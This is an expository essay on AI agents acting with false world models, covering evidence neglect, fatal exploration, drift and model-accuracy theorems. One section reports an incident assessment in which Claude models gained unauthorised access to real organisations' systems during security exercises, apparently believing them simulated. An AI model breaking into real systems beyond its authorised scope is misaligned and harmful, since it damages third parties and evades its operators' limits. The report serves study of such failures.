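Language-model agents can still fail to act on evidence that they are wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) examined failed runs by such agents on long tasks. In 68 of them, or 72%, the agents had received evidence against their mistake before its effects appeared. They acted on the evidence in only 7 of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. For example, an agent responsible for checking results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

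Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agent ran into the same difficulty in a different form. The replanning methods described earlier avoid this because the robot marks the obstacle on its map before it plans again.

A study of failed runs can't show how often agents correct themselves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analysed 119 successful runs by language-model agents in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. The agents accepted 593 false conclusions about how the games worked and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. They won these games without correcting the other 142. Human players corrected 11 of 15 false conclusions. Because the agents' runs were all successful, their correction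 rate may be as unrepresentative as the one from failed runs.

Agents may also overlook evidence that would have helped them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested agents in environments that contained ready-made solutions to their tasks. In over 90% of attempts in one set of tests, agents saw the description of a command that would return the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack curiosity about things they did not expect. Some of the agents may instead have treated the command as cheating, which would make the result a poor measure of how they handle evidence. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a clearer case, "belief inertia", in which an agent keeps its beliefs about a simulated household even though it can see that things have changed. This happens both in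 agents that are only prompted and in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret signs that their surroundings were real. When separate copies of one model saw the same signs without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

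It is less clear how far the false belief caused the behaviour. In reruns, Anthropic gave that model clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements. Another model stopped once it realised its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. The incidents also show why success has to be judged by a standard outside the task as the agent understands it. A model that made progress on its exercise by breaking into a real organisation was not succeeding by its designers' standards.

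### Lessons that come too late

An agent that takes every observation seriously may still discover an error in its model only by falling into a trap, like the office robot whose battery runs flat where nobody will rescue it. The robot then has good evidence that its model is wrong but can no longer act on that evidence.

No agent can find out about every possible trap without risking one. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a day and has a button it has never pressed. In one possible environment, pressing the button raises its earnings to 1 a day forever, and in another it reduces them to zero forever. The two environments are otherwise identical, so the agent cannot tell them apart until it presses the button.

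Let p be the probability that the agent ever presses the button. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so p is the same in both. In the long run, the agent's average loss is 0.5(1 − p) a day in the first environment, where it should press, and 0.5p in the second, where it should not. These losses add up to 0.5, so at least one must be 0.25 or more, however intelligent the agent is. To guarantee a smaller loss, the agent needs other evidence of what the button does, or help from someone who already knows.

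Many proofs about reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which in every computable environment eventually do about as well as anyone could from their present position. This standard is much weaker than low regret, because an agent at the bottom of a pit still meets it if nobody could climb out.

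Even this standard is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action keeps reward close to the maximum forever. They prove that, with probability 1, an agent that meets the standard eventually either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. The agent will therefore either destroy itself or become unable to. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because almost any capable agent in the real world has the means to destroy itself.

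The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose an agent has tried some course of action ten times and will never try it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after an eleventh try. The agent never makes that try, so it does badly there and isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any finite number of tries.

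Suppose each try has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent. The chance that it survives n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If ε is 1%, the chance is at most about 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

The theorem doesn't specify when destruction happens, so it might come long after the agent has finished any useful work. The theorem also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment and must eventually do well in all of them. It no longer applies if an agent gives up that guarantee.

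AIXI may stop exploring. In a simplified example, Cohen and colleagues give an agent two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 at every step from then on. The agent starts with a 50% probability that the second action will never give a reward, and it values each step's reward at 90% of the one before. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying the action and will never find out if it begins to give rewards at step 200.

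Whether AIXI's lack of exploration is a defect depends on the environment. Leike and Hutter treat it as a fault because it lets a bad prior control the agent indefinitely. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues call it reasonable in a world where exploration can be fatal. Both groups are right about the cases they consider, but an agent may not know which case it is in.

### Exploration, advice and caution

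Exploration is a remedy for untested beliefs. In the example of two options yielding 0.5 and 0.8 points, an agent that tried the second at random in 1% of rounds would wait about 100 rounds for its first try. It would lose about 30 points in that time, compared with 300 over a thousand rounds if it never tried. Harrison and colleagues show that two modified versions of the short-sighted pricing policy keep the seller's total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers come. They do this by avoiding prices at which the two demand curves predict nearly the same sales, so the seller learns which curve is correct exponentially fast.

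An agent can succeed without deliberate exploration only in easy problems. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that an agent that always takes the apparently best option succeeds when the results of each inferior option are enough to reveal that it is inferior. Any reasonable method would also succeed in those problems. The agent with the sure 0.5 faces a harder problem, because getting 0.5 every time gives it no information about the other option.

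Exploration works only if the agent can survive its mistakes and will believe what it finds. A seller can experiment with prices when a wrong one loses a single sale and another customer will arrive, but not when the first wrong price would bankrupt the business. Exploration would not have helped the Minecraft planner either, because it had already seen its plan fail and still repeated it.

Advice can replace some of the dangerous trials. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. In the long run, Mentee also does at least as well as the mentor.

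Mentee was tested on a simulated grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor to choose on about 7% of steps.

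The guarantee depends on the mentor avoiding whatever the designers are worried about, and on the mentor's policy being one that Mentee considers. It also covers only exploration, so Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own judgement, if it wrongly applies what it has learned to a new situation. Cohen and colleagues describe a stronger result by Vanessa Kosoy for simpler environments. If the agent copies only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state, and the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite. This works only where the same states recur.

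An adviser can also be mistaken. People who should have known told Claude that it had no internet access, and they were wrong. An agent that trusts its adviser completely will adopt the adviser's false beliefs, so an agent that relies on advice still has to notice when its observations contradict what it was told.

An agent can be cautious without an adviser. Cohen and colleagues list several methods, such as taking only actions that the agent can probably undo, staying close to familiar states, or choosing the action with the best worst case. In all of them, the agent uses its model to identify dangerous actions, and that may be the part of the model that is wrong. A robot that wrongly believes it can climb back up a slippery bank will judge the descent to be reversible. Testing dangerous actions in a simulator has a similar problem, because the simulator must contain the same traps as the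 real environment.

Too much caution also leaves beliefs untested. The agent with the dogmatic prior is extremely cautious, which keeps it from discovering its error. To avoid both untested beliefs and permanent mistakes, an agent has to experiment where mistakes do little harm and be careful where they can't be undone. It therefore has to know roughly which mistakes are permanent before it makes them.

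Cohen and colleagues suggest that human childhood is a partial solution. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from mistakes, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. The child explores freely within those limits and learns enough to judge later dangers without testing them. This combines all three remedies, but it works only if the parents know where the traps are and the wider world resembles the protected one.

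## Keeping up with a changing environment

An agent can also end up with a false model without having made a mistake, because a model that once matched the environment may later stop matching it. This is called drift, and it has three sources.

The environment may change independently of the agent, as when a builder insulates a house. The agent's own behavior may also change the environment. If drivers notice that a certain kind of self-driving car always gives way, they will start cutting in front of it, and the car's model of other drivers will become false. New learning may also damage what the agent had already learned. Suppose a heating controller serves a small room, where each unit of power adds 4 degrees, and a large room, where each unit adds 2. If the controller can store only one value of ĝ, it loses the right value for one room whenever it learns the right value for the other,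 although neither room has changed.

### A heater that outgrows its model

The controller described earlier stores ĝ = 4, but each unit of power really adds g = 2 degrees. Suppose the owner improves the insulation every year, so that g rises by 1 a year, and the controller never revises ĝ. Each evening it starts with 20/4 = 5 units, and each correction then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − g/4.

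| Years | g | Degrees above outside after the first attempt | Each error is multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | Warms up to the target |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 0 | Correct at once |
| 4 | 6 | 30 | −0.5 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 6 | 8 | 40 | −1 | Swings between 40 and 0 |

After two years the model is true because the house has changed to match it, while the controller has stayed the same. The house then keeps changing, which makes the model false again, but the controller keeps reaching its target for nearly four more years and fails only when g reaches 8.

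Anyone who judged the controller by its results would get little warning. After four years the errors on successive attempts are 10, 5 and 2.5 degrees, as they were at the start, but they now alternate between too warm and too cold. The clearest sign comes late, when g is 7.6 and each correction reduces the error by only a tenth, so that halving it takes about seven corrections.

### How fast to forget

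The controller can adapt by repeatedly re-estimating g. With a perfect thermometer it would need only the latest reading, but if the thermometer is noisy, it has to average several readings, including older ones that reflect how the house behaved before it changed.

Suppose a quantity x moves by a random amount w, with variance q, between one measurement and the next. Each measurement is y = x + v, where the noise v has variance r. The agent moves its estimate m a fraction μ of the way towards each measurement:

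new m = m + μ(y − m)

If the error before the measurement is e = x − m, the error before the next one is (1 − μ)e − μv + w. The three terms are independent, so their variances add up. If P is the variance of the error,

new P = (1 − μ)²P + μ²r + q

The error variance is steady when the new P equals the old one, which gives

P = (μ²r + q)/(μ(2 − μ))

With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the error variance P is about 0.51 when the step size μ is 0.01, 0.11 when μ is 0.1, and 0.35 when μ is 0.5. With the smallest step, the estimate lags behind the changes, and with the largest, it follows the noise too closely. The best step size is about 0.095. If q rises to 1, the best step size is about 0.62, and even with that step the error variance is 1.6.

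An agent that stays ready for change is less accurate when nothing changes. If the quantity stops moving, an agent that keeps μ at 0.1 still has an error variance of 0.05, whereas averaging all its data would bring the variance toward zero.

But averaging everything is far worse if the quantity does move. An agent that gives equal weight to n measurements has an error variance of roughly r/n + qn/3. With the same r and q, this is lowest after about 17 measurements, and further data makes the estimate worse. The variance reaches about 3.3 after 1,000 measurements and 33 after 10,000. An agent that assumes nothing changes would leave out the second term and calculate its error variance after 1,000 measurements as 0.001, so its confidence would keep growing even as its estimate got worse.

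### How much change an agent can survive

The tracker gets a measurement at every step whatever it does. An agent that learns only about the options it tries has a harder problem. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) quantify the difficulty for an agent that chooses among K options for T steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. They define the total change, V, as the sum over all steps of the largest change in any option's average reward. They measure regret against taking the best option at each step.

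They prove that no method can guarantee regret below the order of (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For a fixed number of options, that is V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The proof constructs an environment whose changes are hard to detect. It divides the T steps into batches of D steps, and in each batch one option, picked at random, has an average reward ε higher than the others. If ε is about 1/√D, then D noisy rewards are too few to identify the best option. The agent loses about ε per step, or T/√D in total. Each new batch adds ε to the total change, so T/D batches add up to T/D^(3/2). Setting this equal to V gives D = (T/V)^(2/3), and the loss becomes V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

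Dividing by T gives an average regret per step of order (V/T)^(1/3), where V/T is the average change per step. The average regret can shrink to zero if V grows more slowly than T, meaning the environment changes less and less over time. If V grows in proportion to T, the average never shrinks, and the agent cannot succeed by the standard of low long-run regret. Because of the cube root, a thousandfold drop in the rate of change lowers the bound on average regret only tenfold.

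An agent can still succeed by a less demanding standard. Suppose the heater's g keeps rising and falling by up to 1% a day, and the controller is always one day behind. The controller misses the target by up to 0.2 degrees every day, so its regret may grow forever in proportion to time. But the building always stays between 18 and 22 degrees warmer than the air outside.

Besbes and colleagues also give a method that comes close to their limit. It runs a standard learning algorithm called Exp3 and restarts it from scratch every D steps. In simulations with two options, V = 3 and up to 40,000 steps, its regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. But the designer needs to know V to choose D.

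### When nobody knows how much will change

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) removed this requirement with an algorithm called MASTER, which runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm for different lengths of time. The short runs can detect large changes quickly, and the long runs can detect small ones. MASTER restarts when the rewards are inconsistent with a stable environment. In most of the settings the paper studies, its regret is at most about the smaller of V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T and √(LT), where L is the number of stable periods. The second bound is smaller when changes are few and abrupt.

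These guarantees leave out constants and logarithms, which are enormous. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that MASTER's tests cannot detect any change in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps. Its regret bound also exceeds T for runs of up to 4 × 10^14 steps. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent's regret can exceed T, so the bound is uninformative over any practical length of time. In runs this short, MASTER does about as well as an algorithm that restarts at random.

 

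The same three researchers and a colleague later developed a more practical method, described in *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It makes an ordinary learning algorithm try a selected set of options at regular intervals, and uses a statistical test to look for shifts in their rewards. When the test finds one, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again. In simulations of 50,000 steps, this gave lower regret than every rival method under both abrupt and gradual change, and it also did best on nine real datasets. The proofs cover abrupt changes, so support for using the method under gradual drift comes more from the experiments. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) instead uses a second learning algorithm to choose the settings that would otherwise depend on V.

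The forced trials are necessary even when rewards contain no noise, because an option can improve while the agent isn't trying it. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 but may later start to give 1. An agent tries the second option in a fraction p of 10,000 steps. If nothing changes, it loses 0.5 on each try, or 5,000p in all. If the option improves, the agent takes about 1/p steps to notice and loses 0.5 on each of them. With p = 0.01, the loss is about 50 in either case. With p = 0.001, the loss is 5 if nothing changes and about 500 if the option improves.

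Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proves that no policy can avoid this trade-off, apart from constant factors, in problems with one hidden improvement. If the agent knew that the total change V was at most 0.1, it could ignore the second option for good, since that option could never catch up. Zhang shows that an agent that doesn't know a limit on V can do worse than one that does by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4). For two options and 20,000 steps, that factor is 10, ignoring constants.

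### Noticing a change and repairing the model

An agent that relearns from scratch when its environment changes discards everything it knew, including what is still true. An agent with an explicit model can instead try to repair only the part that has become false.

Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, describe a planning agent that does this. After each episode, the agent simulates its plan in its model and compares the states it expected with those it observed. It then calculates an inconsistency score,

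C = Σ γ^i ‖observed state i − expected state i‖

where γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. If C exceeds a threshold, the agent concludes that the environment has changed. It tries adding fixed amounts to the numbers in its model, singly and in combination, until it finds a version that brings C below the threshold.

They tested the agent on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. In the seventh episode, without telling the agent, they changed the pole's length and either gravity or the cart's mass. The agent returned to its best performance within about 20 episodes, on average over five trials. The performance of a neural network that learned by trial and error fell further after the change, and the network had to learn its new behaviour from scratch.

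The two example repairs each changed only one number. One added 0.3 to the length of the pole, and the other added 1 to gravity. Since each experiment had changed two numbers, the repaired models were still false. A wrong value for one number can compensate for a wrong value for another, as the self-tuning regulator's wrong α did. CartPole is also a favourable test, because the agent's model has only seven numbers to adjust and the agent can reach the correct settings. No setting would have been right if the change had been a second pole.

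Later systems apply the idea more widely. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a harder version of CartPole, a game called Science Birds and a task in Minecraft. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) aims to recognise a change as soon as it affects the task and to work out what changed from few observations.

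Systems that use language models can rewrite the structure of a world model as well as its numbers. In *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), one language model writes a program that predicts the result of every available action, and another chooses the actions. The system checks each prediction against what happens. If a prediction is wrong, the system prompts the first model for a new program, giving it up to eight examples of the errors and up to 40 recent steps.

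The robot planner in *EMPIRIC* (2026) has more ways to respond. For example, if its model of the glue predicts that two glued blocks will rise together but they separate, the planner can change its plan, gather more information, revise its estimates or edit its simulator. Experiments use up the same limited number of steps as the task.

Checking beliefs can hurt an agent's performance more than it helps. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) tests agents that can pause to check their beliefs about the environment. Checking made their beliefs more accurate, but it used steps they needed for the task. One version chose its checks without considering how uncertain the agent was. Its beliefs also became more accurate, but it succeeded in only 8.2% of tasks, compared with 20.5% for the version that considered uncertainty.

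### From noticing to revising

Software agents face drift because the tools and data formats they rely on keep changing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that language-model agents store, reports that few current systems check for these changes before something fails.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how well agents cope when their environment changes. They took computer tasks that an agent had already solved and changed one thing the solution depended on, for instance by making a folder read-only. They kept the goal the same, checked that the task was still possible, and did not tell the agents about the change. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven language models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

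Models that were better at the original tasks were not reliably better at adapting. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks but only 61.9% after the changes, while Kimi-2.6 fell from 92.7% to 74.7%. When Singh and colleagues used the instructions to tell the models what had changed, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so most of the difficulty was in working out what had changed and responding during the task.

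Agents had to revise their strategy as well as notice the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. A language model decided which stage each attempt had reached, so these figures depend partly on its judgements.

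*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different problem. The agent had to discover a hidden rule that determined the best of four actions, and the rule changed partway through without notice. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67, the highest of eight models, and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by only 6.2 points, so most of the shortfall came from failing to learn the rule in the first place. More testing didn't guarantee a better result, since the model that ran the most tests came third.

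### Environments that respond to the agent

In the cases so far, the environment changes independently of the agent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, as well as to the actions themselves. Its main example is the self-driving car. Suppose a company has one of its cars drive carefully on some days and assertively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which day is which and treat the car the same on both, so careful driving may get better results. If the company then makes all its cars drive carefully every day, other drivers learn to cut in front of them. Journeys take longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears.

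One of their simplified problems illustrates this with numbers. Let p be the fraction of the time the car drives assertively. An assertive action earns 10p on average, and a careful one earns 5 + 10p. The careful action earns 5 more for any p, but a car that is always careful earns 5, while one that is always assertive earns 10.

A learner that estimates the value of each action will settle on careful driving and earn 5. Exploration won't help it, though it would help an agent with an untested belief. If the careful car occasionally drives assertively, it earns almost nothing, because other drivers still expect it to give way. Its estimates are all correct for the policy it follows, but they don't account for how the value of each action would change under another policy.

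Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if each of its actions is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. The best policy may not be ratifiable, as in the driving problem.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he predicts the agent will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that almost always takes the action with the higher estimated value can't do that, so it keeps switching. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win earns 1 and a loss costs 10, simulated agents moved from one choice to the next in ever longer cycles, although Bell and colleagues could not prove that they would never settle. An agent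 could avoid this problem by estimating the value of policies instead of actions, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical that would be.

When an environment contains other learners, they change their behaviour as they learn about the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that the agent should predict how they will change rather than rely on repeating what worked in the past. Since they are also predicting the agent, it has to predict its own actions too.

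Such an agent's predictions converge to the truth even if the future differs from the past, as long as one of its hypotheses correctly describes the whole world, including the agent. This kind of change isn't drift, because the model already includes the rule that governs it. For example, a heating controller whose model included a yearly rise of 1 in g would stay correct as the insulation improved. The condition is very hard to meet, and the paper meets it for a wide range of possible worlds only by giving its idealised agents a reflective oracle.

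An agent's predictions about itself can also change what it does. Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They will betray each other if each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, but will cooperate if each predicts that the other will make the same choice.

### Losing the ability to learn

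Drift can also start inside the agent. A neural network stores what it learns in shared numbers called weights, so training on a new task can overwrite an old one, much as the controller with two rooms overwrote ĝ. Researchers have studied this "catastrophic forgetting" since the 1980s. Mixing old and new tasks helps prevent it. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of a small model's training tasks with altered versions, its success in changed environments rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, while its success in unchanged ones barely changed (56.2% compared with 56.9%). But the model was trained on both kinds of task together, and forgetting is worst when one kind is learned after the other.

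Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. For example, a unit in a network might output max(0, x + b), where the input x is always between 0 and 1. If one large correction pushes b down to −2, the output is zero for every input, and a small change in b has no effect on it. The usual training method adjusts each number according to the effect of a small change, so it never adjusts b again.

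In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues measured this kind of damage in networks trained on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. The networks kept their ability to learn when the researchers continually reset a few of the least useful units to random values.

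The language models that Singh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested did not face this problem during their tasks, because their weights stayed fixed and they adapted only through the text of the task so far. The agent in *Think Once, Act Fast* keeps what it learns in a separate program. Neither method can wear out the network, but neither corrects a false belief stored in its weights, so the belief can return as soon as the text or the program is missing.

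## How accurate a successful agent's model must be

The heater reached its target even though its controller stored the wrong number, but many other agents with false models fail. A theorist can also assume that an agent succeeds and work out what must be true in its model.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent doesn't need to carry a representation of it. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) had claimed to prove nearly the opposite. More recent theorems suggest that how much of a model an agent needs depends on how many different goals it can reach and how far ahead it must commit to its actions.

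### The good regulator theorem

A regulator, in Conant and Ashby's sense, is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat. The system is in some state s, the regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. For a heater, s might be the weather, r the power and z the temperature of the room. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means giving them the lowest possible entropy:

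H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system always responds to the same system state with the same action. They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states, r = h(s).

Suppose cold and mild days are equally common. On cold days, a heater always brings the room to 20 degrees. On mild days, it picks at random between a setting that gives 20 degrees and one that gives 30. The room is then at 20 degrees on three-quarters of days and at 30 on the rest, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. If the heater always picks the 20-degree setting on mild days, the entropy falls to zero. A regulator that chooses at random between actions with different outcomes can always lower the entropy by favouring one of those actions, so an optimal regulator never does this. It may still choose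 at random between actions with the same outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator doesn't.

Conant and Ashby concluded that engineers and brains must model the systems they regulate. Their proof doesn't support this, because in it any rule that sets the regulator's action as a function of the system's state is a model, even if the action is always the same. If one setting happened to suit all weather, a heater stuck on that setting would count as a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. The proof also judges regulators by how low they keep the entropy of the outcome, not by whether they reach a goal. A heater that held a room at exactly 5 degrees all winter would be optimal by this measure. Conant and Ashby conceded that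 an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is needlessly complex.

Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this definition, like a similar one in control theory, covers systems that use no internal model, so neither result is evidence that agents need one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

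Conant and Ashby's remarks on feedback make a better case for models than their theorem does. Feedback cannot keep an outcome perfectly constant, because the regulator can respond only after an error occurs. But when a cow stands in an icy wind, its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood cools at all. This works only if the extra heat roughly matches the cooling the wind would have caused, so the cow's body needs something like a prediction.

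Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator its information in two stages and having it store something between them. Suppose a heating controller reads its outdoor sensors in the morning but doesn't receive the owner's chosen room temperature until the evening. If the owner always chooses the same temperature, the controller can store a single power setting and discard the sensor readings. If the owner might choose any of many temperatures, the controller has to store any information from the readings that could affect the setting for any of those temperatures.

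Wentworth proves that if the regulator acts optimally, stores as little as possible and faces varied enough tasks, what it stores is equivalent to the full set of probabilities that Bayesian updating would give for the system's states. The tasks are varied enough if, for any two different sets of probabilities, the best action differs in at least one task. This conclusion is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but it also requires much stronger conditions, since few real agents act optimally or store the bare minimum.

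### Beliefs supplied by an observer

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can still interpret any agent that keeps a system within bounds as having and updating beliefs about its environment.

In their framework, the agent has an internal state x, which determines its action and changes with what it senses, and the environment has a state y. The observer first decides which combinations of x and y count as good. The observer then finds a set R of good combinations that the system never leaves once it is inside. When the agent is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

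ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

After each observation, the agent's new belief includes every state that a perfect reasoner starting from the old belief would still consider possible. It may also include states that the reasoner would have ruled out, which Virgo and colleagues treat as forgetting. The proof uses only the fact that the system never leaves R. If the old belief allows a state, R must therefore also contain whatever that state leads to.

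In the heater example, such a belief can be far from the number stored in the controller. Let the environment's state be g, the number of degrees that each unit of power actually adds, and suppose the room must stay within 2 degrees of its target of 20. With a stored value of 4, each correction shrinks the error for any g between 0 and 8, so a room that is within bounds stays there. R can therefore contain every pair of power u and response g, with g below 8, for which gu is between 18 and 22. When the power is 10 units, the observer attributes to the controller the true belief that g is between 1.8 and 2.2, although the controller still stores 4.

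A belief attributed in this way can be false only when the system is outside R, because inside R the actual state y is always one of the states in ψ(x). On the heater's first attempt, at 5 units, the attributed belief that g is between 3.6 and 4.4 is false, and the room is 10 degrees too cold. The belief becomes true on the fourth attempt, at 9.375 units, which is also when the room first comes within 2 degrees of its target. On this interpretation, the agent's success guarantees that its belief is true, so the theorem cannot be used to determine how false an agent's beliefs could be without preventing success.

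Virgo and colleagues allow the agent's supposed model to describe a different environment from the real one. The observer could therefore also interpret the same heater as believing that each unit adds 4 degrees and that an open window takes away 4u − 20 degrees. At 10 units, the supposed loss is 20 degrees and the belief correctly predicts a reading of 20. This interpretation passes the same test of consistency even though no window is open, so the heater's success does not settle which of the two beliefs it has.

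Some interpretations are also trivial. A doorstop satisfies the theorem because it keeps a door open, but it has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They accept that many agents lie between the two, and they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

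### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a stricter definition of a model. A model must give a probability for each result of each action that is close to the true one. The paper proves that anyone can recover such a model from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, without looking inside the agent.

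Suppose a robot must push a sticky door 10 times, returning to it after each push, and each push opens the door with probability p. The robot succeeds if it first moves left and the door opens at most k times, or if it first moves right and the door opens more than k times. It therefore has to choose between left and right before the first push. The table shows the better choice when p = 0.3.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Better choice |
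|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | At most k |

An observer who doesn't know p can set the robot this goal for each value of k and see at which k its first move changes. If the robot chooses perfectly and switches at k = 3, p must be between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes and a switch at k = 30, p must be between about 0.296 and 0.306. The observer can recover the whole model by doing the same for every state, action and result.

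Real agents don't choose perfectly. Richens and colleagues assume only that, for every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ = 0.1, the robot might choose a condition with a 48% chance over one with a 52% chance, but not one with a 40% chance over one with a 60% chance. Its switch can therefore come a little early or late. The resulting estimate p̂ satisfies

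|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the depth of the goal, the number of smaller goals that the agent must meet in order. A goal with 50 pushes has a depth of 101, because each push counts as two smaller goals and the opening move as one. The table gives the bound for p = 0.5.

| Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

The bound tightens as the agent fails less often and as its goals get longer. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. Even if an agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving goals of depth 10,001, its choices determine p to within 0.022.

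The bound is weakest for rare events. With δ = 0.1, a depth of 1,001 and p = 0.001, the permitted error is 0.0015, which is larger than p. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that the event is possible, like the heater's controller, whose model had no state for a mains failure.

The result also fails for goals that the agent must reach with its next action, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Suppose two buttons each open a door with the same probability. Either button is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so the agent's choice reveals nothing about it. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can narrow down any of the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for such goals.

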